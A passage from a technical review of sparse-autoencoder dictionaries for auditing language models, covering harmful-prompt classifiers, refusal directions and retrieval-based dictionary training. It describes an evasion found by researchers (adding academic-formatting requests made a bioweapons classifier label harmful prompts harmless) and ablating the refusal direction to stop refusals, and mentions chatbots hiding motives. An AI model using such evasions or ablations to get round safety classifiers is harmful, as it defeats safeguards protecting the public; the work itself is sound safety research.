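Kantamneni and colleagues also doubted that latents had much of an advantage over raw activations. Using public dictionaries, they found that latents from the last token outperformed raw activations on 2.2% of 113 classification tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the prompt, as Bricken and colleagues did, raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% when the classifier on raw activations could also learn which tokens to weigh most heavily. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the bioweapons data, so latents could still have an advantage on Anthropic's task.

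The evidence from tasks closer to Anthropic's is mixed:

- Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that classifiers on raw activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Latents did worse on the new jailbreaks, and fine-tuning the dictionary on chat text closed only about half the gap.
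- Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite for personal information in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. Classifiers that had learned only from synthetic messages carried over to real ones much better when they used latents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained the dictionary on general web text that included Japanese, because many of the users wrote in Japanese. It did not need to oversample names and addresses.

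Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most. In a test that suggests why, they subtracted the dictionary's reconstruction from Sonnet's activations and trained a classifier on the residual. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. The researchers did not investigate further, but suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, leaving a trace of each one in the residual. If so, the result is little evidence that the dictionary is missing latents. Either way, an auditor who sees only the latents discards a residual from which a simple classifier can still detect a bioweapons prompt.

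### The academic-formatting latent

Latents had one clear use in these experiments, which was to show what the classifier had learned. Bricken and colleagues examined the latents with the largest weights and read the prompts that activated them. One latent with a large negative weight fired on instructions about the format of academic publications, so these instructions made the classifier more likely to label a prompt harmless.

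In three of the synthetic collections, this latent fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a feature of its training data that was unrelated to whether a prompt was dangerous. When the researchers disabled the latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but stayed about the same on the human-written set. The latent had been raising scores on text that happened to share this feature with the training data.

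To see whether an attacker could exploit this, they took 300 harmful prompts and made three versions of each, adding a different request for academic formatting to each version. The classifier labeled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. The prompts also fooled the classifier trained on raw activations, which had learned the same regularity without anyone noticing. When the researchers searched for a weakness using raw activations alone, they found polite closing phrases, which fooled either classifier far less often.

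The researchers ranked latents by their weight in a classifier and read the labelled prompts. This led them to a flaw in their own data that they had not thought to look for, though they had still chosen bioweapons as the subject.

Such a discovery doesn't always require a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionary latents to notice that AI text ended with a full stop more often than human text in a dataset containing both. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

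Similar accidents are common in safety data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that classifiers for malicious prompts mainly learn the format of instructions and certain trigger words. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and checked which latents depended on a particular dataset. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B lost at least half their weight when one dataset was removed from training.

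Removing these latents does little to fix the problem. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried overlapping information. For Anthropic's classifier, adding harmful prompts with academic formatting and harmless ones without it would be a better fix, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

The same risk applies to a dictionary's training text, so the new bioweapons latents may partly represent the format of the synthetic documents. Two phrases from a latent's top examples are not enough to rule this out. A better check would be to test whether the latent activates on human-written passages about the same subject and on harmless passages in the same format.

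### Covering a danger already on the list

Anthropic's researchers used their knowledge of the danger at every step. They searched the original dictionary for bioweapons latents, generated text on the subject, and ranked the new latents by how well they separated harmful biology prompts from harmless ones. The experiment shows that a dictionary can represent a known topic in finer detail, but it offers no evidence that oversampling would have revealed bioweapons to someone who had not thought of them.

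If an auditor worried only about science in general had oversampled biology papers, some of the same latents might have formed. The researchers did not report trying this, although it would have been a better test of whether oversampling can find unknown dangers.

Covering known dangers can still be worthwhile. Bioweapons could cause enormous harm, so a company that releases a model needs to guard against them whether or not it also finds unexpected dangers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a safeguard against known dangers, particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A simple linear classifier on Claude's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger system. In 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability. Developers can therefore do much to guard against a known danger with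 labelled examples and a classifier on activations, and the case for a specialised dictionary depends more on whether it helps people understand what the classifier has learned.

A list can also protect against some things that are not on it. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic conversations, leaving out one kind at a time. The remaining kinds still gave about 90% of the improvement on the missing kind for detecting harmful replies, and about two-thirds for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instructions. An auditor writing examples of harmful advice can therefore miss a few varieties without losing much, but failures to follow instructions have less in common, so the auditor would have to think of more of them beforehand.

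*Qwen-Scope* (2026) notes that safety training data built from categories that people design can miss rarer kinds of unsafe behaviour. It proposes running the existing safety data through a dictionary, finding safety-relevant latents that the data never activates, and generating new examples for them. This could reveal a harm that nobody had listed, but only if the dictionary already has a latent for that harm. Anthropic's largest dictionary had few latents for bioweapons until the researchers added the bioweapons text.

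## Finding refusal with chat text and with web text

In the bioweapons experiment, Anthropic's researchers added text on the exact subject they cared about. Two months later, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested a much broader choice of training data. It compared a dictionary trained on ordinary chatbot conversations with one trained mostly on web text, to see which better represented refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

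Refusal suits this comparison because researchers already had a way to locate it in a model's activations without a dictionary.

### The refusal direction

The method needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers give both to a chat model, record the activation at the last token before the reply, average within each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x(h_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x(s_j)$$

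Here $x(h_j)$ is the activation for the $j$-th harmful request and $x(s_j)$ the one for the $j$-th harmless request. The result $r$ is called the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that removing $r$ from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless ones. Because $r$ has this effect on behaviour, a dictionary meant to capture what the model computes should be able to represent it.

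To check whether it does, the researchers replaced each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and took the same difference. The fixed offset $b$ cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\, d_i$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on each set. Each latent contributes its own direction, weighted by how much more strongly it fires on harmful requests. If one latent corresponds closely to refusal, a single term gives most of $r$. Without such a latent, $\hat{r}$ either points somewhere else or has to be pieced together from many latents, none of which means much by itself.

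### Two dictionaries for one small model

Kissane and colleagues studied Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. They trained two dictionaries on its middle layer with the same settings, giving each 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text. The text for one came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the text for the other came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations between people and various chatbots. They wrapped each Pile passage in Qwen's chat formatting, as if a user had typed it, so both kinds of training text contained the markers that open and close a turn.

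The table shows how well each dictionary reconstructed activations on both kinds of text. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces.

| Dictionary training text | Text used for the test | Latents active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |

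Each dictionary did 6 or 7 percentage points better on the kind of text it was trained on. From these figures, the web dictionary looks slightly worse on chat text but still usable.

The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers ranked the latents in each dictionary by their weight in $\hat{r}$ and found the combination of the top few that came closest to $r$. One latent from the chat dictionary fit $r$ better than 32 from the web dictionary.

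The top latents also fired on different text. In the chat dictionary, the two with the largest positive weights fired on the formatting markers at the end of harmful requests, one of them often when the request was sexual. In the web dictionary, the top latent also fired on formatting markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers interpreted both sets of latents using the same 4 million tokens of chat text, so the choice of inspection text can't explain the difference. However, they describe their reading of the examples as shallow.

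The web dictionary's latent closest in direction to $r$ fired on words related to harm, such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suspect the difference arises because text that mentions harm is common in the Pile, while requests for help with it are rare. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had a similar gap before Anthropic added bioweapons text.

The researchers then tested how the closest latent from each dictionary affected the model's behaviour. They removed the latent's direction from all of the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat-trained latent suppressed refusals more than removing the web-trained one, and slightly more than removing $r$ itself. The researchers checked some replies by hand to make sure the model still produced sensible text, but did not measure how much the change harmed its other abilities.

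### What the text has to contain

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M include refusals as well as harmful requests, but two further comparisons suggest that the refusals are not the only reason the chat dictionary did better. If they were, an auditor would need text that shows the behaviour they are looking for.

Kissane and colleagues trained another pair of dictionaries on the base version of the model, before chat training, using the same two collections of text and the same formatting. They then measured how well each dictionary represented the chat model's refusal direction, $r$. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed $r$ more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and its closest latent was also nearer to $r$. The choice of text therefore mattered more than whether the activations came from the base model or the chat model.

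The second comparison used only the users' instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without the replies. The resulting dictionary still beat the web dictionary at reconstructing $r$ and in many of the other tests, even though it was trained on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many as the web dictionary.

The smaller amount of text may have hurt less than expected. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) varied the number of distinct activations while keeping training length fixed. For dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction levelled off at 40 to 80 million distinct activations in the longest runs, and reusing those worked nearly as well as collecting more. But Ghosh and colleagues found that individual latents keep becoming more reproducible after that point.

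Training repeatedly on the same sample can't supply a feature that is missing from it. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it never appears among $U$ tokens is $(1-p)^U$. A sample of 100 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of missing a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so Koriagin and colleagues offer the formula as motivation, not as a guarantee. It helps explain how a well-chosen sample of 100 million tokens could be more useful than a poorly chosen one of 400 million.

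The two comparisons rule out different explanations, and neither rules out both. Using the base model removes the effect of training the model to refuse, but the conversations still contain refusals by other chatbots. Leaving out the replies removes those refusals, but activations at the end of a harmful request may already reflect that the model is about to refuse. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, think that Alibaba trained the base versions of the later Qwen2.5 models on a substantial amount of conversation. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, its base model may also have learned something about refusal.

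Even so, the chat dictionary relied on a much coarser guess than a red-team prompt does. To find out what a chatbot refuses, a red-teamer has to write a particular request and read the reply. Kissane and colleagues did not have to pick out the harmful requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M or get the model to answer them. Someone who knew only that the model was a chatbot could have chosen the same text. A correct guess at the domain, without one at the concept or trigger, was enough to get a refusal latent into the dictionary.

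Chat text was enough because a large collection of chatbot conversations will include many harmful requests, even if no one selects for them. Refusal is also easier to find than a rare flaw because it is a common and intended behaviour of chat models.

Kissane and colleagues also trained their chat dictionary only on chat text, rather than on a mix of domains. As the table shows, one drawback is that it was about as weak on web text as the web dictionary was on chat text.

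### From base models to chat models

The researchers tested one very small model and trained one dictionary for each combination of model and text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents when they differed only in random seed. Dictionaries of the type that Kissane and colleagues used were more stable, but the exact comparison of one latent with 32 could still change in another run. The advantage of chat text is more convincing because it appeared in several measures and on both versions of the model.

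Later work on larger models supports the view that the text matters more than the model version. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on the base versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 2 billion tokens of general text for each. Testing on chat text instead of general text, still with the base model, raised the share of variance that the dictionary failed to explain by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 or 3 points. Both switches made very little difference for the Qwen2.5 models, so the researchers suspect that the base versions of those models had already been trained on conversations.

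Galichin and colleagues explain the transfer by "feature drift", the idea that fine-tuning a base model into a chatbot mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. To test this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they selected latents from the base dictionary that fired more on harmful requests in the chat model, then combined them to approximate $r$. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

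The best single latent reached 0.10, and 64 latents together reached 0.51. Yet removing the direction built from those 64 latents worked as well as removing $r$ itself, reducing the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. The base dictionary therefore contained enough to control refusal, but it was spread across many latents, and an auditor reading labels one at a time might not recognise it.

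When the researchers ran the same requests through the base model instead of the chat model, only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same, and the resulting direction was much less effective at changing the chat model's behaviour. If the feature drift explanation is right, a label based on the base model's activations may describe what a latent did before fine-tuning and miss its new role. An auditor could reuse the dictionary but would need to inspect it with activations from the chat model.

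Chat text can also improve an existing dictionary. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained public dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the chat model's activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt refusal direction and the real one rose from 0.86 to 0.98. These figures are higher than Galichin's partly because Yeo and colleagues used the full reconstruction instead of 64 selected latents.

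General measures showed little of this improvement. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted web text and harmful requests about equally well with either version. The difference was clearer on the model's own replies, where the extra error caused by the replacement fell by about three-quarters or more. They considered this unimportant for their study, which looked for latents in requests, but it might matter more to an auditor studying what a model does while answering.

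Transfer may be weaker near a model's output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing strictly left to right. Dictionaries for the base version worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

### Web-trained dictionaries that did find refusal

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models using only educational web pages, and still found a latent that increased refusals. To find it, they wrote one request for help with hacking and a reply that declined it, then chose a latent that fired often and strongly on the reply. They added this latent's direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B, aiming to make it refuse everything. On XSTest,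 a set of safe and unsafe prompts, refusals rose from 69% to 95% of the unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% of the safe ones. Adding a random latent's direction instead nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts.

He et al. did not train a chat-text dictionary for comparison, so we can't tell whether chat text would have produced a better latent. Their latent also fired on the words of a refusal, whereas $r$ comes from the end of the request, before the model has written anything. Web pages contain many apologies and polite refusals, but few unanswered requests for help with a crime. A web-trained dictionary could therefore have a latent for the language of refusal without having one for the point at which a model is about to refuse.

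*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found latents consistent with this. It compared models declining a question with models answering it wrongly, using a dictionary trained on general text. The refusal direction separated into latents for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and other aspects of tone. Only one of these latents promoted the word "As", which often opens a refusal, and that word accounted for the causal effect.

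A larger dictionary may also make up for less suitable text. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using documents like those in its original training data. The dictionary had about 64 times as many latents as those of Kissane and colleagues, so it had room for much rarer concepts. The researchers used chat text only afterward, when they applied the dictionary to conversations with fine-tuned versions of the model. According to Galichin and colleagues, the study identified features for a "misaligned persona" that already existed in the base model and became stronger when fine-tuning on harmful data made the model misbehave more broadly.

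### Google DeepMind's chat dictionaries

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got poor results when they used latents to detect harmful intent, and wondered whether unsuitable training text was the cause. They had trained their public dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on general text formatted as user prompts, much like the web dictionary for Qwen. They then trained new dictionaries entirely on chat data, including replies generated by the model, and separately fine-tuned the old ones on such data. Both approaches improved detection by about the same amount.

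Smith and colleagues then added the prompts used to train their harmful-intent classifiers to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, and saw no significant improvement. They caution that their measurements were noisy, so they could have missed a small benefit. But if adding the exact prompts from the task makes little difference, an auditor who doesn't know the right prompts may lose little by using ordinary conversations.

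Training a dictionary on very specific text could make it less useful. A reader asked what would happen if the training text were mostly refusals. One of the Qwen researchers guessed that the dictionary would split the few concepts present into many niche combinations, but nobody had tested this on refusal.

The dictionary's reconstruction also lost some information about harmful intent. On new datasets and jailbreaks, a classifier using the reconstruction did worse by 0.048 than one using raw activations. Fine-tuning on chat reduced the difference only to 0.039.

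Google DeepMind has since made chat fine-tuning part of its standard procedure. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started with dictionaries trained on general text and fine-tuned them for each Gemma 3 chat model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used the model's own replies to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another public collection. They chose text that matches how people use the models, and did not have to predict which dangers an auditor would later look for.

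### Knowing the target in advance

Kissane and colleagues could have built their chat dictionary without any interest in refusal, but to test it as they did, they needed 64 pairs of requests already sorted into harmful and harmless. They computed $r$ from these pairs and used it to judge the reconstruction and pick the closest latent. They ranked the other latents using the difference between the two sets of requests. An auditor without the pairs would have the same refusal latent among 32,767 others and no obvious reason to look at it first.

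The choice of pairs also determines which kind of refusal the test measures. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance. These included responses to harmful requests, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for crime and general safety were close, at 0.89, but those for missing information and wrongly declined requests were almost at right angles.

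Adding any of these directions made the model refuse more often, with a similar rise in wrongly declined requests, but the wording of the refusals differed. Among the latents behind each direction, Joad and colleagues found a small group shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of more specialised ones. A dictionary could therefore score well on the direction for harmful requests and still lack many of the specialised latents.

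A missing latent is harder to interpret when there is no direction to compare it with. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the general-text dictionary had several latents for refusal but none for confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer. A dictionary trained on chat text with many invented answers might have had one. But the model may have no single feature for confabulation, in which case no choice of text would help.

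## Expanding a few seed examples by retrieval

Kissane and colleagues could download a million chatbot conversations, but nobody has made such a collection for most subjects, and an auditor may have only a few examples to start from. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a few examples as a search query to build a much larger training set.

The Specialized Sparse Autoencoder method starts with a small "seed" set of text about a subject. A search program retrieves the most similar passages from a large general corpus. The researchers then take a dictionary already trained on general text and fine-tune it on the retrieved passages, using the ordinary loss for reconstruction and sparsity. The fine-tuned dictionary has the same number of latents as before, but concepts that are rare in general text and common in the retrieved passages are now more likely to get a latent.

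The search can assemble a set of texts in which the dangerous concept is common, so an auditor doesn't need to start with one. This requires seeds that resemble text containing the concept, and the way the search program ranks passages determines what counts as resemblance.

### Ranking passages by words, meaning and influence

Muhamed and colleagues compared three ways of ranking passages. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the seeds, giving more weight to unusual words and adjusting for length. Contriever is a neural network that converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It can match a passage about falling objects to a seed about gravity even if they share no technical terms.

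TracIn ranks passages by their influence on the dictionary itself. Training on a passage $z$ moves the dictionary's parameters a small step $\eta$ against the gradient of the loss on $z$. To a first approximation, the loss on a seed $z'$ then changes by

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on $z$ also lowers the error on the seed. TracIn ranks passages by this dot product, largest first.

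Computing a gradient for every passage in a large corpus takes a lot of compute, so the researchers first used BM25 or Contriever to cut the corpus to 1% of its size, then reranked the remaining passages with TracIn. The first search may discard a passage that activates the same feature as the seeds but has different words and a different subject, and TracIn can't recover it.

### Physics papers and toxic text

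For their main experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as seeds. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens, roughly 1,500 times as many, from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents. They then took a public dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and fine-tuned it on the retrieved text. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on all of OpenWebText. The comparison is fair because both dictionaries had extra training and only the choice of text differed.

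They then replaced the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted 4.8 million tokens of physics papers. Keyword retrieval did better than the baseline, and embedding retrieval did better still. Reranking the results of either search with TracIn added a small further gain. The training text came from web pages, so the advantage carried over to a different kind of writing.

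The researchers also tested the dictionaries on 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions. Embedding retrieval again did better than keyword retrieval, which did poorly on this format. Training repeatedly on the seeds themselves improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the dictionary had fitted the layout of the papers. This is a reason for auditors with only a few examples of a danger to use them mainly for searching rather than for repeated training.

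Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether rare concepts have latents, since better reconstruction doesn't show this. They listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on retrieved text covered many more of the rare tokens than the baseline did, and these were often physics terms. The test is indirect because a latent can promote a rare word without responding to the concept behind it.

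They repeated the experiment with toxic language, expanding 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million. The baseline was again a dictionary fine-tuned on OpenWebText, and the ranking was similar, except that embedding retrieval alone beat keyword retrieval with reranking. They tested these dictionaries only on more text from the collection that supplied the seeds, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gains would hold in another format.

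Physics and abuse are also easy to search for, because the web has plenty of both and each has a distinctive vocabulary. Examples of a model hiding its motives may be scarce and have no distinctive vocabulary.

### Five biographies

The smallest seed set contained five short biographies. Muhamed and colleagues used them to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile and fine-tuned a set of dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wanted to repair a classifier that predicts whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse.

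The classifier had learned to rely on gender because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was only 24.4% for the worst of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses). The repair method, SHIFT, finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's answers and switches off those that concern gender. A dictionary with more precise gender latents should allow a cleaner repair.

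| Dictionary used for the repair | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.5% is the percentage-point difference between the first two rows. It shrinks to half a point once the classifier is retrained on the original biased data with the gender latents switched off. For comparison, a classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%.

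The tests with smaller dictionaries are closer to an auditor's problem. The researchers kept only the first 4,096 latents of the general dictionary, to imitate one that lacks the latents a task needs. Retraining the classifier recovered little of the loss, but fine-tuning the smaller dictionary on the retrieved text before the repair recovered most of it.

The baseline is weaker here than in the physics experiment because the general dictionaries had no extra training. Some of the gain could therefore come from further training on any text. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, since 8 million tokens is a small addition to the 2 billion the dictionaries had already been trained on.

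The researchers used five ordinary biographies as seeds and didn't have to find examples of gender bias. Many of the newly active latents still responded to gendered names and pronouns. As with refusal and chat text, guessing the right domain brought in the relevant concept. But gender appears in nearly every biography, so almost any five would have worked.

The repair needed much more knowledge. The researchers ranked latents by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set, then used labelled examples to decide how many to switch off. Someone who didn't suspect gender could have built the same dictionary but would have had no reason to rank the latents that way.

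### Giving badly reconstructed text more weight

Some concepts are rare even within the retrieved text, and an average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a different average, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had introduced for machine learning in general. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

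$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\Big)$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. In training, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$ (AIhub, *tilted empirical risk minimization*, 2021).

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs three passages well, with a loss of 1 each, and a fourth badly, with a loss of 9. The mean is 3. At $t = 1$ the tilted loss is

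$$\log\Big(\frac{3e^{1} + e^{9}}{4}\Big) \approx 7.6$$

The table shows how quickly the fourth passage comes to dominate.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight of the fourth passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary mean) | 3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 43% |
| 1 | 7.6 | 99.9% |
| 500 | just under 9 | practically 100% |

Suppose there is a fifth passage, about the danger the auditor is looking for, with a loss of 20. If the search finds it, the tilted loss at $t = 1$ is about 18.4, and nearly all the training effort goes to that passage. If the search misses it, the tilted loss stays at 7.6, and the passage has no weight however large $t$ is, because it has no term in the sum.

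The weights also depend only on the loss, so a garbled web page can get as much weight as a rare and important idea. Li and colleagues suggest using the same formula with a negative $t$ to reduce the influence of outliers. Someone has to decide whether the unusual examples in a dataset are noise or what the audit is meant to find.

Muhamed and colleagues applied tilts of 500 and one billion within each small batch of training data, so training relied mostly on the worst example in each batch. With physics text, this gave latents to more of the rare tokens. Reconstruction was about as good as with the ordinary loss when 85 to 100 latents fired per token, but worse outside that range.

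The latents also became easier to describe. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict which new passages would activate the latent. Its predictions were more accurate for the tilted dictionary than for the baseline. Retrieval with the ordinary loss had not improved these predictions, although it had improved the reconstruction of physics text.

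The researchers' explanation is that tilting produces broader latents, which miss fewer cases but give less precise control. They suggest tagging the latents that respond to rare dangers and investigating whenever one fires strongly. But an auditor would already need a list of the dangers to tag these latents.

### Adding a domain to an existing dictionary

Later methods mostly start from a large body of text on a named subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text alone. These dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Google DeepMind's general ones. Their remaining errors were also harder to predict linearly from the activations, which suggests that they missed fewer simple features. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair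 cells of the inner ear.

An auditor who has identified the right domain still has to choose text from it. About 94% of the medical examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions. This could be a poor choice for auditing the medical chatbot that secretly promotes one manufacturer's drugs, because exam questions rarely contain promotional language. Searching for text similar to a few seed examples of biased advice might find more useful text than searching for the word "medicine".

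Specialising a dictionary can also damage its coverage of everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues measured this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025). They took a Qwen 2.5 7B dictionary trained on educational web pages and adapted it to chemistry in several ways, each using a billion tokens of chemistry text.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, chemistry |
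|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tune the whole dictionary | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| Add 1,024 new latents and train only those | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tune, then copy back the 1,024 latents that changed most | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| Train a second dictionary on the first one's errors | 71.9% | 71.6% |

The last method is their own, SAE Boost. It leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a small second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict the part of each activation that the first failed to rebuild:

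$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second dictionary has no fixed offset, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires, which seldom happens on general text. Adding latents to the original dictionary worked slightly better on chemistry, but more latents fired on each token.

Fine-tuning the whole dictionary, which is also the last step of Muhamed and colleagues' method, gave the best result on chemistry and by far the worst on general text. Muhamed and colleagues used much less text, so fine-tuning may have done less damage to general performance in their runs. An auditor who doesn't know where a flaw lies would still benefit from keeping the general dictionary alongside the specialised one.

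SAE Boost needs a lot of training text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the extra latents were so poorly formed that they reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. The problem disappeared after about 200 million tokens, 14 times as many as the physics search retrieved. That much text is available for the study's three main domains (chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates), but may not be for a narrow danger.

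Reusing text might help. In the scaling-law study, Koriagin and colleagues found that 40 to 80 million distinct activations were enough for Python code and mathematical text, as well as web text, but they didn't test this on second dictionaries like those in SAE Boost.

Dictionaries can be trained on errors without choosing a domain first. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a series of dictionaries on the same general text, each on the errors left by the ones before it. Once the first dictionaries have captured the common features, rare ones should make up more of the remaining error. But the later dictionaries get no more examples of those rare features, because the text is the same.

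### How close the seeds must be

Suppose a corpus has $N$ tokens and the search retrieves $n$ of them, including a fraction $r$ of all the places where a concept occurs. The concept's frequency in the retrieved text, relative to the whole corpus, rises by a factor of

$$\frac{rN}{n}$$

When 10 million tokens are retrieved from a corpus of 10 billion, a search that finds every occurrence of the concept makes it 1,000 times as common in the retrieved text as in the corpus. A search that finds a tenth of the occurrences still makes it 100 times as common. If the seeds are unrelated to the concept and the search does no better than chance, the concept is no more common than it was in the corpus. If the search favors text without the concept, the retrieved text may contain none of it.

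So the seeds can be quite far off and still help a great deal. But retrieval can only find examples already in the corpus, and there may be none of a behaviour that came from later fine-tuning. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens occurs only ten times in this ten-billion-token corpus. Ten examples may be too few for a latent to form, even though the concept's frequency in the retrieved text is above the threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. Anthropic's researchers avoided this limit by generating new text about bioweapons, but a dictionary trained on such text may learn the style of machine-written documents.

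Some coverage can also come from text that is near the target. *SAeUron* (2025) used latents from an image generator's dictionary to stop the generator from producing a chosen artistic style. When the dictionary was trained on only half of the 50 styles, this worked 99.8% of the time for those styles and 51% of the time for the others. But the training data was already in the right domain, because the unseen styles were artistic styles too.

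It's harder to say which texts are relevant to a hidden flaw in a language model. Muhamed and colleagues mention detecting deception as a possible use of their method, but they didn't test it. Given five stories about a dishonest politician, an embedding search would probably retrieve articles about politics, because most of the stories' content is political. The auditor might get detailed latents for elections and scandals, but none for the state a chatbot is in when it conceals a motive. Seeds from several unrelated settings that share only concealment would be a better query, but the auditor would then have to guess the concept as well as the domain. Muhamed and colleagues list dependence on the seeds as a limitation of their method.

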